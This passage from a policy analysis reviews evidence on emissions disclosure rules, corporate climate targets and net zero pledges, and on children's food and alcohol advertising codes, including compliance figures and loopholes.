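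An earlier study by Qian and Schaltegger found the opposite among the Global 500, where better disclosure between 2008 and 2012 was followed by better performance. Li and his co-authors suggest that the world's largest companies face too much scrutiny to keep up empty claims for long. They may be right, but in that case scrutiny produces the benefit, and smaller companies that answer the same questionnaire should not expect it.

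Answering CDP therefore seems to be linked to greater efficiency in some companies. The main evidence that it lowers total emissions is the association found by Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal, and the other studies offer little support.

### Britain's compulsory rule

Since 2013 Britain has required companies incorporated there and listed on a main stock exchange to publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. They must also give an intensity ratio, which is emissions divided by a measure of activity that the company chooses. The board approves the report, and including false information is a crime. Companies elsewhere in Europe had no equivalent duty at the time, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

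Witney collected the main estimates. Downar and colleagues found that British companies cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 8% compared with European ones. Grewal gives their result as 14–18%, possibly from a different version of the paper. Jouvenot and Krueger found a 16% fall in absolute emissions and a 21% fall in intensity. Baboukardos and colleagues also found lower emissions after the disclosure rule, with the largest reductions at big, visible companies.

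Tang and Demeritt were more sceptical. They found that 72% of the 139 companies they studied changed their emissions by less than 10% between 2014 and 2015, and that about three-quarters had followed a steady trend, up or down, since 2012. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it may seem, because a cut of 8% relative to foreign companies, spread over several years, would be hard to see in a single company's yearly figures.

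The studies by Grewal and by Jouvenot and Krueger matter most here because they follow companies that had already disclosed voluntarily. If publishing a figure were enough to change a company's conduct, these companies would already have changed, and the law should have made little further difference. Grewal's study is the cleaner test. Witney describes Jouvenot and Krueger's companies as voluntary disclosers, but according to Grewal some of them already had to report under the European Union's emissions trading scheme.

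Grewal compared 150 British companies that disclosed their emissions voluntarily with 281 such companies from other countries between 2004 and 2019. She dropped 46 British companies and 94 foreign ones that had changed how they reported around the time of the rule, so that a new method of counting would not be mistaken for a real cut. She also left out countries that introduced greenhouse gas regulations during the period. The British companies' emissions fell by about 12% relative to those of the foreign companies.

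| Estimate for the British rule | Change in absolute emissions | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues, compared with European companies | about −8% (Scope 1) | similar |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | −16% | −21% |
| Grewal, compared with foreign volunteers | −11.8% | −11.7% |
| Grewal, 79 matched pairs | −11.8% | −15.4% |
| Grewal, compared with private British companies | −20.5% | −17.1% |

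Cleaner electricity could also explain the fall. When a country's power stations burn less coal, the Scope 2 emissions of companies there fall even if the companies do nothing. Grewal adjusted for the carbon intensity of each country's grid. She also compared the listed companies with 45 private British companies that answered CDP but were not subject to the rule. Both groups used the same grid, but the listed companies cut their emissions more. This comparison gives the largest fall in absolute emissions in the table, but the private group is small, so the estimate is probably imprecise.

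False reporting does not seem to explain the fall in emissions either. Grewal found similar reductions among the 85 British companies with third-party checks on their figures and the 65 without. Hsueh's American results suggested that such checks mattered, but the British companies without them still faced prosecution for false figures.

The British studies all rely on one rule in one country, so anything else that affected listed British companies from 2013 could distort every estimate. Companies that disclosed only when the law forced them may have reacted differently from Grewal's volunteers. The results don't extend to Scope 3 emissions, which the rule did not cover. Witney thinks companies probably made the easy reductions, which they can make only once.

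### American power plants and the 25,000-tonne line

Starting with 2010 emissions, the United States has required facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report to the EPA. The rule does not limit what they emit. The EPA publishes the figures on a searchable website with maps. The rule covered about 8,000 facilities, which produced roughly half of the country's emissions.

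Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the reporting rule's effect on power plants, for which the government already had data on small facilities and on earlier years. They compared about 2,000 coal, oil and gas plants from 2004 to 2018. After the rule began, carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour fell by 7% at plants that had to report, relative to those that did not. Other versions of the test gave falls of about 4% to 10%. The older data had been public but hard to use, so any effect came from making the figures more visible.

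Cheap natural gas could explain some of this result. Coal and oil plants that had to report were more likely than others to change their main fuel, and gas emits much less carbon for the same heat. Yang and co-authors argue that the reporting threshold is arbitrary, so the price of gas cannot explain why a coal plant just above it would switch more often than one just below. That argument works for plants close to the threshold, but they compared all plants on either side, and a large coal plant may have had other reasons to switch that a small oil-fired plant lacked.

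The reporting threshold also gives owners a way to look cleaner. When an owner had both reporting and non-reporting plants, emission rates at the non-reporting plants rose by an estimated 25% to 56% compared with plants whose owners had no reporting plants. Yang and his co-authors conclude that owners moved emissions to plants that did not have to report them. Bennear found a similar problem with the reporting thresholds in the toxic release inventory.

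The 7% fall did not show up when the researchers averaged emission rates across all of an owner's plants. The 2021 paper already reported this result, and Yang, Muller and Liang stress it in the version they later published in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, writing that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

Evasion may not have cancelled the whole benefit. The researchers inferred from emissions per megawatt-hour that owners had shifted emissions to smaller plants, but moving output to a small plant does not raise its emission rate unless it has to use older equipment or dirtier fuel to produce more. Owners could also shift only a limited amount. A plant below the reporting threshold emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year, and the average owner had about four reporting plants and one or two others, so an average owner could hide at most about 50,000 tonnes there.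 A 7% cut at a single plant emitting 1 million tonnes saves 70,000.

The company-level test is also imprecise. Only about 7% of the yearly company records, roughly 50 in all, came from owners with no reporting plants. That comparison group is too small to rule out a modest fall in companies' average emission rates. So the study gives good reason to doubt that a 7% improvement at reporting plants reflects a company-wide improvement, but it does not show that companies failed to lower their emission rates.

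Outside the power industry, Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that American facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public. Most of these industries had no data from before the programme. According to Yang and his co-authors, Tomar had only 2010 as a baseline and compared the American facilities with Canadian ones, which had different reporting rules. One year is not enough to check whether emissions in the two groups had been following parallel trends.

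Earlier state laws suggest that requiring disclosure is not enough by itself to lower emissions. By the time of Matisoff's study, 18 states required large emitters to report their carbon dioxide emissions, starting with Wisconsin in 1993. He found that these laws changed neither the carbon intensity nor the total emissions of power plants. Companies have little reason to worry about figures that few people can find, and these figures were available only from state energy offices and could be incomplete or out of date. CDP's answers, by contrast, were in a searchable database.

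### Why would compulsion work?

Nobody has established why British companies reacted to the 2013 rule. Witney reviews several explanations and finds none of them proven.

Investors may have put pressure on companies. Jouvenot and Krueger found that institutional investors reduced their holdings in high emitters after the rule, but there is no direct evidence that this led companies to cut emissions. Companies do not follow their cost of capital closely and tend to ignore small changes in it. The American evidence is suggestive at best. Reporting plants owned by S&P 500 companies reduced their emission rates by about 11% more than other reporting plants did. But when Yang and co-authors compared plants with listed owners to those with other owners, the difference was not statistically significant.

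Companies may also have found savings once they had to measure their emissions. Tang and Demeritt's interviews offer some support for this, since companies in energy-intensive industries said they cut emissions to save money. But this explanation does not fit Grewal's volunteers well, because they had been measuring their emissions for years before the rule.

Compulsory reporting in 2013 gave those volunteers new information, because it included their competitors' emissions figures. A company that had looked clean among the volunteers might look worse once everyone had to report. Grewal found that companies whose relative position worsened later made larger cuts, especially if they had told CDP that climate change threatened their reputation. She also found larger cuts in high-emitting industries, particularly at companies that expected new regulation. This suggests that some saw compulsory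 reporting as a first step towards a carbon tax.

Both patterns are correlations. Companies in high-emitting industries may simply have had more cheap ways to cut emissions, and Witney sees no causal evidence that comparison with competitors drove the reductions. The rule also made companies that had stayed silent disclose their emissions, and at the same time it made all companies measure them in a similar way, put the figures in the annual report and made directors answerable for them. Grewal could isolate only one of these changes. Volunteers that already published their figures in their annual reports cut emissions about as much as those that had to move their figures there, so the place of publication probably mattered little to them. No study has separated the effects of the other changes.

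The American programme may soon allow researchers to test the effect of ending disclosure. In September 2025, according to a fact sheet from the EPA (2026), the agency proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitters and suppliers. It then moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026 (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that about 8,200 large emitters were affected and that the agency expected to finalise its decision by the new deadline. Power plants report their fuel use separately to the Department of Energy. If those records continue after the EPA's website stops publishing new figures, researchers could use them to see whether emission rates at large plants rise again.

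## What happens when a company misses its own target? Corporate climate targets

Many companies publish their emissions and also set a target for cutting them, such as 25% between 2010 and 2020. A target has an amount and a deadline, so it should be one of the easiest voluntary promises to check.

### The targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets first fell due in large numbers in 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu traced their outcomes in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025). They used companies' answers to CDP and kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. That left 1,041 companies, whose Scope 1 emissions made up about 5% of the world's total. The average target was a cut of 24%.

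CDP asks companies every year how much of each target they have completed. The researchers classified each target by the company's last answer about it.

| Outcome | Last answer about the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Complete | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | Incomplete in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020 | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | Incomplete in an earlier questionnaire, then no further answer | 320 | 31% |

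For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and leave the target out of its answers from 2019. Jiang and her colleagues counted a company as failed if it missed any of its targets. They counted a company that met one target and dropped another as achieved, and they excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether. These last two choices probably make dropped targets look rarer than they were.

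Only 15% of these companies dropped their targets in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances. Targets disappeared most often in the energy sector, where about 39% of companies never reported an outcome and only two reported a failure.

### Success rates of 88% and 61%

The success rate is 88% among companies that disclosed an outcome (633 of 721) but 61% among all companies that made a promise (633 of 1,041). Anyone scoring AI companies' commitments also has to choose whether to count companies that disclose no outcome.

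The true rate probably lies between the two, because some companies met a target they had stopped mentioning. Jiang and her colleagues could check this for the 117 companies that had abandoned a target to cut total emissions, by comparing each company's 2020 emissions with its target. They found that 63% would have missed, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). That is about 74 companies, compared with the 88 that reported a failure.

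If the same proportion held for all 320, about 118 of them met their targets, and the overall success rate was (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041, or 72%. This is a rough estimate, because companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

Companies were more likely to let their targets disappear in countries where the law required some environmental disclosure (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in less regulated countries may be falsely claiming success, since the outcomes are self-reported. Companies can meet a requirement to publish emissions without reporting what happened to their targets.

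### Who noticed the failures?

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. In 26 of these reports the company acknowledged the failure, but only 16 of the 26 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets, but none issued one about missing or dropping a target.

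The press covered three of the 88 failed targets, none of those that disappeared, and only 48 of the 633 that were met. The researchers searched for particular words in headlines, so they would have missed articles that mentioned a failure only further down. Even so, few investors or customers can have learned of a failure from the news.

Jiang and her colleagues then looked for four kinds of penalty:

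- **Share prices.** They measured returns and trading volume over three days around the release of CDP's data to investors, the publication of companies' own reports and any press coverage.
- **Shareholder proposals.** They counted environmental proposals at American companies.
- **Media sentiment.** They used scores that rate how favourable environmental news about a company is.
- **Environmental ratings.** They used scores from two large rating providers, MSCI and Asset4.

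For the last three, they used difference-in-differences to compare companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, and found no significant penalty. In a follow-up test, however, companies that missed an easy target received lower MSCI scores.

These tests could have missed a slow reaction, because CDP gave investors the 2020 results in October 2021 and the data on proposals, sentiment and ratings end that year. With only 88 failures, they could also have missed a small penalty. But trading volume did not rise either, which suggests that investors were not using the information at all.

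Companies did benefit from announcing their targets, as media sentiment and both sets of environmental ratings improved afterwards. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, puts the gains at 1.3% for sentiment, 2.1% for the Asset4 score and 3.9% for the MSCI score. These gains are modest, but a company that gets them for announcing a target and loses nothing by missing it has little reason to set only targets it can meet.

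The press covered only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the missed targets, and over roughly the next two weeks the companies' shares did 4.2% and 5.8% worse than expected. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Share prices move for many reasons, so two cases prove little about the size of the penalty. But no company that kept quiet about its failure received any coverage of it, which gives managers a reason not to disclose a missed target.

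### Did companies replace the missing targets with stricter ones?

Not every company that dropped a target was hiding a failure. Finnair had promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. By 2020 its financial statements no longer mentioned this target, but the airline had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies quietly gave up and others moved on to more ambitious targets. As a group, they cut their emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years.

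But stricter replacements seem to be the exception. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) collected targets from the public reports of nearly 3,000 listed American companies. Of the companies with a target, 83% had revised one before its deadline. About 15% of the revisions made the target more ambitious, 42% made it less ambitious and 44% left the level unchanged. These figures cover all revisions, not only replacements for the vanished 2020 targets, but they make it unlikely that most of the companies whose 2020 targets vanished were raising their ambitions.

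Setting a new target with a later deadline can help a company avoid being held to account, even if the new target is stricter. Aldy and colleagues calculate that the electric utility Xcel Energy missed its targets for 2012 and 2017. In 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030. That promise may be sincere, but nobody can fully test it until 2030. Delaying cuts also adds to warming, which depends on the total carbon emitted over time and not only on emissions in the final year.

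Outsiders often struggle to find out that a company has changed its target. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives examples from the Net Zero Tracker, a database that records such changes. UBS disclosed a ten-year delay on page 44 of a sustainability report and said it had "replaced" the target. HSBC moved its net zero date from 2030 to 2050 and, on a web page, described the target as "revisited". Shell did print its old targets beside the new ones, but in small print on page 49.

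### Do net zero pledges reduce emissions?

A company with a net zero target promises to cut its emissions as far as it can and to balance the rest by removing greenhouse gases from the air, usually by about 2050. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) followed nearly 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. The number with a net zero target or something similar rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 by 2024.

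Companies that already manage climate issues well are more likely to adopt these targets, so Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that adopted a target with others that had not yet done so but were similar in market value, emissions, climate management, region and industry. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

Emissions fell slightly at the companies with targets relative to the companies they were matched with, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from none. A second dataset, which measures emissions per unit of physical output such as a tonne of steel, pointed to a larger fall, but it covered only about 200 companies, too few for matching.

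This rules out a large early effect but not a gradual one. A company that pledged in 2021 and then cut its emissions by the same amount each year to reach zero in 2050 would have cut only about 10% after three years. Emissions data are noisy, so the test could miss some companies that are keeping their pledges.

Management can change faster than emissions, so Dietz and Hastreiter also examined 13 management practices. On a simple count, companies with targets did not pull ahead, partly because the others were catching up on basics such as publishing a climate policy. The researchers therefore also gave each practice a weight that depends on how rare it is:

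weight = log((*N* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

Here *N* is the number of companies and *n* the number that follow the practice. With 1,400 companies, a practice that 140 follow counts about 22 times as much as one that 1,260 follow. When practices are weighted this way, companies with net zero targets did improve more than the companies they were matched with. They made progress on demanding practices such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price, a cost per tonne of emissions that a company uses in its own decisions.

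But the improvement often began in the year before the company announced its target, especially among companies that announced in 2021. Companies that announced in 2020 made the largest gains, but there are no earlier data to show whether those gains also began before the announcement.

Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a pledge tends to formalise a direction the company is already taking. This is the most natural reading, but the timing does not prove it. A board that plans to announce a target in the spring may order the preparatory work in the autumn, in which case the pledge caused the improvement that preceded it. A new chief executive may also want both the target and better management, which matching on past performance cannot detect. If pledges mainly signal change rather than cause it, they can still inform investors, but pressing a reluctant company to make one may achieve little.

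A company can also meet a target through cuts that the law would have caused anyway. Suppose a carbon tax makes it profitable for a company to cut its emissions from 100 units to 70. The company announces a 30% target and meets it, but the tax caused the entire cut. Aldy and colleagues stress this problem and note that some companies base their internal carbon prices on the taxes or permit prices they already face.

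### How investors react to a pledge

Share prices move when companies announce climate targets, which suggests that some investors believe the targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023. Over the five trading days around an announcement, the company's shares did on average 0.235% worse than expected. The fall was larger for companies with more credible records, such as those whose emissions figures had passed a stringent outside check. Emissions per unit of revenue later fell significantly at the more credible companies but not at the others.

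Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that some companies making pledges do intend to cut emissions, and that investors can tell which ones and expect the cuts to be expensive. The evidence is not strong, though. Only 53.5% of the announcements had a negative reaction, and other research on American companies has found that share prices rise after such pledges. The link between a worse share-price reaction and larger later cuts was clear only in some versions of the test.

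Their finding on pay is more useful for judging what makes a promise work. Among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to cut their emissions intensity significantly. Companies choose their own pay schemes, so the more committed ones may be more likely to tie pay to these goals. Still, doing so gives managers a personal reason to care about a target that the press and shareholders ignore.

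### How many large companies are behind now?

*Emission Impossible*, Jones's 2026 report for the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with a Scope 1 target, 58% reported that their Scope 1 emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. The figure was 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3.

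These companies may still meet their targets. Some may have made large cuts before 2021, and others may be waiting to replace equipment. The better record on Scope 2 depends partly on accounting. The median company's Scope 2 emissions fell by about 59% when companies counted their renewable electricity contracts and certificates, but by 39% when they used the average emissions of their local grids.

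The Environmental Defense Fund's *Beyond leaders and laggards* found that 46% of the companies in its sample reported being on track for their own targets. Accenture's *Destination net zero 2025* (2025) measured companies against a common goal instead, and found that only 16% of the world's 4,000 largest were on track for net zero in their operations by 2050.

Some of the shortfall comes from how companies set the targets. Alison Taylor, a business-school professor, told Trellis for *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* that the usual advice was once to aim too high, to signal ambition and prompt change. Punishing every miss could therefore encourage companies to set easy targets. It would be better to make them report the outcome of every target, including those they have replaced, so that companies that are open about their misses are not the only ones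 to attract attention.

Jiang and her colleagues saw their results as support for a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to make companies disclose their targets and yearly progress. The commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but suspended it almost immediately because of legal challenges, and in May 2026 it signalled that it would rescind the rule. Researchers who want to repeat the study for targets ending in 2030 cannot rely on CDP alone, because Aldy and colleagues found that by 2023, 58% of the listed American companies with a known target appeared only in the database built from companies' own reports, not in CDP's data.

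## Does keeping to a numerical limit serve its purpose? Food and alcohol advertising codes

Companies nearly always keep to advertising codes, whereas they often miss their climate targets or stop mentioning them. A food or drinks company can look up who watches a programme before buying a slot, so staying within a limit mostly takes planning. It is harder to tell whether children see less advertising for sweets and beer as a result.

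### What the limits allow

Food codes combine two kinds of limit. An audience limit determines whether an advertisement counts as directed at children, usually by the percentage of the expected audience who are children. If it does, nutrition criteria determine which products it may promote, by capping nutrients such as sugar and saturated fat. A company whose cereal fails the criteria may not advertise it during a cartoon, but may do so during a talent show that the whole family watches. Alcohol codes use only an audience limit, since no alcoholic drink is suitable for children.

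The American food code, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI), began in 2006 with ten companies. Participants now include Coca-Cola, General Mills and Hershey, according to FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026). The EU Pledge began in 2007. Its 21 companies account for more than 80% of food marketing spending in the European Union, according to the World Federation of Advertisers' *WFA's progress report on the EU Pledge responsible marketing to children initiative* (2025).

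The current American rules are in BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Core Principles* (2026), and the Canadian ones are in Ad Standards' *Guide for the Restriction of Food and Beverage Product Advertising to Children* (2026). Australia's are in the *Food & Beverages Advertising Code* (2021), written by the national advertisers' association, the AANA. The American spirits industry sets its own limit in DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025).

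| Code | Whom it protects | Share of the audience at which it applies | Earlier limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American food code | Under 13 | 30% or more | Up to 50%, then 35% |
| EU Pledge | Under 13 | 30% or more | 50%, then 35% |
| Canadian food code | Under 13 | More than 15% | None (the code began in 2023) |
| Australian food code | Under 15 | 25% or more | 35% |
| American spirits code | Under 21 | More than 26.2% | 50%, 30%, then 28.4% |

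All these limits apply to the share of children in an audience, not the number. Suppose a family programme has 10 million viewers, 25% of them children. An advertisement shown during it reaches 2.5 million children and complies with a 30% limit. The same advertisement during a children's programme with 300,000 viewers, 80% of them children, reaches 240,000 children and breaches the limit. A company that moves its advertisement from the second programme to the first complies with the code and reaches about ten times as many children. Canada's 15% limit would rule out the advertisement on both programmes.

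Whether this is a flaw depends on the code's purpose. A limit on children's share of the audience makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from singling out children, because it leaves them free to advertise to adults. The stated purpose of the Canadian guide is to restrict advertising "primarily directed to children", not advertising to other audiences. Parents and health officials, however, usually want children to see fewer of these advertisements wherever they appear.

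The way audiences are measured gives advertisers further leeway. Under the American food code, compliance depends on the audience a company expected when it bought the slot, which for television is based on a yearly average for that block of time. An advertisement therefore doesn't breach the code just because a single broadcast attracts far more children than usual. In Canada and Australia, reviewers consider the product and the style of the advertisement as well as the audience percentage.

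Nutrition criteria matter as much as the audience limit, because a lenient standard is easy to meet. At first each American company wrote its own criteria. According to Healthy Eating Research, an American research programme, companies adopted uniform criteria at the end of 2013 and stricter ones in 2020. In Europe, Medical Xpress (2019) reported a study in which 48% of 2,691 packaged foods sold in 20 countries failed the EU Pledge's criteria. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre judged the World Health Organization's competing model for Europe to be stricter overall.

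### Compliance and exposure in Europe

In 2024, compliance with the EU Pledge was high, but children still saw advertisements for products that fail the pledge's own nutrition criteria. Independent monitors reviewed television advertising in six countries from January to March and found that 98.7% of it complied. They also found that the average child under 13 saw 1.05 advertisements a day from member companies, of which 0.88 were for products that fail the criteria.

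These results are compatible because the failing products appeared mostly in programmes where children were a minority of the audience. Still, 84% of the members' food advertisements that children saw were for products the companies had agreed not to advertise to children, compared with 88% for viewers of all ages (3.30 of 3.77 a day). If the pledge had steered these products away from children, the mix they saw should have been clearly healthier than the mix for all viewers, but it was only slightly healthier.

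Children saw far fewer of these advertisements than the average viewer. That may be because they watch less television, or because companies have withdrawn from children's channels altogether, which would cut the number of advertisements they see without changing the mix.

The industry's own figures over time suggest that withdrawal played some part. FoodDrinkEurope's *Advertising to children* reports that children saw 52% fewer television advertisements for members' failing products than in 2005, and 42% fewer for all members' products. The failing products' share of the members' advertisements that children saw fell by about a sixth (0.48 ÷ 0.58 = 0.83), and most of the improvement came from a general fall in the companies' television advertising. The comparison also starts two years before the pledge and includes no companies outside it, so it has the same weaknesses as the early claims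 for the 33/50 programme.

Critics regard the pledge as a way to avoid regulation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said voluntary restrictions only "reassure policy makers on paper" and "buy time" for the food industry (FoodNavigator, *Our children are fed with ads promoting unhealthy foods*, 2021).

Results were already split between reassuring and worrying in 2013, when Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein reviewed evidence from several countries in *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children*. Industry-sponsored reports showed very high adherence to voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed research found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Bias may explain some of this difference, but the two groups also measured different things. Industry reports gave the share of signatories' advertisements that broke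 the rules. Academic researchers more often counted all the advertising for unhealthy food that children saw, including advertisements from companies that had never signed and in programmes that no code covered.

### What changed in North America

Two early studies found little sign that the North American codes had improved the foods companies advertised to children. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, compared food advertising on American children's television before and after the code began. They found no significant improvement, and in 2013, 80.5% of the foods advertised were still in the poorest of their three nutritional categories. Their data came from just before the uniform nutrition criteria took effect, so the result mainly applies to the period when companies set their own criteria.

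In Canada, Potvin Kent, Dubois and Wanless (2011) compared signatories of an earlier code with other food companies during children's favourite programmes. The signatories advertised products that were less healthy than those of the non-signatories. This doesn't show that the code made advertising worse, because makers of sweets and sugary cereals face the most criticism and so have the most reason to sign. Dirtier chemical companies were likewise more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

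The best evidence that the American code changed conduct comes from recipes. When CFBAI announced its uniform criteria in 2011, about a third of the products that its participants were then advertising to children did not meet them. The criteria limited cereals, for example, to 10 grams of sugar per serving. Companies had to change the recipes of the failing products or stop advertising them to children. Reformulation also helps children who never see the advertisements, so it is more valuable than what the audience limit can achieve alone. But there is no comparison with similar products from companies outside the code to measure this benefit, and manufacturers were also under pressure to cut sugar for other reasons.

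Food advertising also largely disappeared from children's programmes. BBB National Programs, which runs the American code, cites a study by Powell and colleagues, *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (2024), which found that the number of food advertisements children saw during these programmes fell by more than 95% between 2013 and 2022. Such a large fall is hard to dismiss, even though children were also moving from broadcast television to streaming.

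According to the same study, American children still saw more than 1,000 food advertisements a year on television in 2022, despite the fall. Most were for unhealthy products, and more than 90% appeared outside children's programmes. Companies had largely stopped advertising food during the programmes that the code covers, but most of the remaining advertisements were in programmes outside its scope.

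### Packaging and online advertising

It is difficult to tell whether companies cut their advertising in one place or moved it to another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, ordered food companies to disclose their spending for *A Review of Food Marketing to Children and Adolescents* (2012). Between 2006 and 2009, spending on marketing to young people fell by 19.5% after inflation. Television spending fell by about as much, while spending on online and other new media rose by 50% from a low base. Some of the money may have moved online, but not all of it, because total spending fell.

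Packaging is the largest gap in the rules. The American, Canadian and Australian codes all exclude it from their main limits, so a company can print a cartoon character on a cereal box even if it may not advertise the cereal during a children's programme. The Canadian code also exempts displays and menus in shops and restaurants. Advertisements that show a company's name or logo but no food are usually exempt too. The guide's example is a restaurant that sponsors a youth sports team and puts its name on the shirts. None of the studies above measured whether companies spent more on these channels because of a code, so it is plausible but unproven that advertising moved there.

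BBB National Programs cites favourable evidence from online media. In a 2024 study of mobile devices, the typical (median) young child saw no food advertisements, and a 2025 study found none on YouTube Kids. On the main YouTube site, children who saw any advertisements saw an average of one for food, and none of the food advertisements appeared in videos made for children.

Such counts leave out much of what children see online, because a snack can also appear inside a video. Under the American code, the appearance counts as the company's advertising only if the company directed, authorised or encouraged it, or reused the video. Audience shares are also harder to establish online than on television. Since January 2026, participants have had to use tools such as age targeting and lists of excluded sites, where available and appropriate, to keep children from seeing advertisements for products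 that fail the criteria. The requirement addresses the weakness in the family-programme example, because a website can show different advertisements to a parent and a child.

### The alcohol industry's limit

American alcohol companies have tightened their audience limit several times, mostly in small steps. Until 2003, at least half the audience had to be 21 or older. That year the FTC (2003) found that advertising for flavoured malt drinks had complied and still reached "a substantial youth audience". The companies required an adult share of 70% from 2004 and raised it to 71.6% in 2011. The beer industry moved to 73.6% in 2022, according to Mondaq's *New age targeting requirements for beer advertising*, and the spirits industry to 73.8% in 2023.

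The changes to the limit since 2011 follow the census. Adults aged 21 or over made up 71.6% of the population in 2010, and InfoLawGroup's *DISCUS and Other Spirits Trade Associations Update Adult Demographic Advertising Guidelines* explains that the 73.8% figure reflects the 2020 count. The limit therefore excludes only programmes whose audience is younger than the country as a whole, and it has become stricter because the country has grown older.

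The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) gives the most thorough compliance figures, because the agency ordered 14 large companies to supply audience data for every advertisement they placed in the first half of 2011. Of these placements, 93.1% met the 70% standard then in force, and they accounted for 97.3% of impressions (one impression is one person seeing an advertisement once). Many of the placements that fell short were on small radio stations, whose audiences are hard to predict. The agency calculated that the new 71.6% standard would have required companies to move only about 1.7% of their placements.

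Across all these advertisements, 85.4% of the audience was 21 or older, so people under 21 received about half the impressions expected from their share of the population. This supports the industry's claim that it mainly reaches adults, but it is weaker evidence that the limit is responsible, because many people under 21 are small children who are in bed when most alcohol advertisements appear.

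The figures also cover only television, radio, print and websites with measured audiences, which together made up less than 40% of the companies' marketing spending in 2011. Displays in shops and bars made up 29%, and sponsorship and public entertainment 18%. The companies' own websites ask visitors for their age. One company reported that this check turned away 38% of visitors, but in surveys as many as half of teenagers admit to lying about their age online.

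### What teenagers saw

Compliance with the alcohol limit was high, but young people's exposure to alcohol advertising still rose. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, a university research group, found that the average television viewer aged 12 to 20 saw 216 alcohol advertisements in 2001 and 301 in 2007. Exposure rose mainly because spirits companies began to advertise heavily on cable television. The stricter 2004 limit may have reduced the rise, but it did not prevent it.

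Even within the limit, companies also advertised more when teenagers made up a larger share of the audience. *Association between adolescent viewership and alcohol advertising on cable television* (2010) examined more than 600,000 advertisements from 2001 to 2006, almost all in time slots where no more than 30% of viewers were under age. Each extra percentage point of viewers aged 12 to 20 was associated with 7% more beer advertisements, 15% more for spirits, 22% more for alcopops (sweet, low-alcohol drinks) and 8% fewer for wine. The researchers adjusted for other features of the audience, but companies pursuing 21-to-24-year-olds would tend to buy the same slots, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were targeting teenagers.

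Independent researchers have also found much lower compliance than the FTC did. Jernigan, Ross and colleagues studied 196,494 alcohol advertisements shown in and around 25 large American cities in 2010 (*Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, 2013). For 23.7% of them, more than 30% of the local audience was under 21. These advertisements produced a third of the exposure among 12-to-20-year-olds.

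The difference comes mostly from the method. Jernigan and colleagues chose 40 national programmes with large youth audiences and measured who watched in each city, whereas companies buying national slots use national figures. A programme can meet the limit nationally but exceed it in Houston. The study shows how much a national average can hide, but it does not mean that companies broke the code with a quarter of all their advertisements.

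Jernigan and colleagues also tested a stricter limit, proposed by the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine in 2003, under which no more than 15% of viewers aged 12 or over could be under 21. The industry's rule counts toddlers as well as teenagers, so a late-evening programme with no small children could have an audience that was one-quarter teenagers, about double their share of the local population, and still comply. Removing the advertisements that exceeded the 15% limit would have cut teenagers' exposure on these programmes by 54%, compared with 33% for full compliance with the existing limit. Both estimates assume that companies would not have moved the advertisements to other programmes.

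### What outside monitoring added

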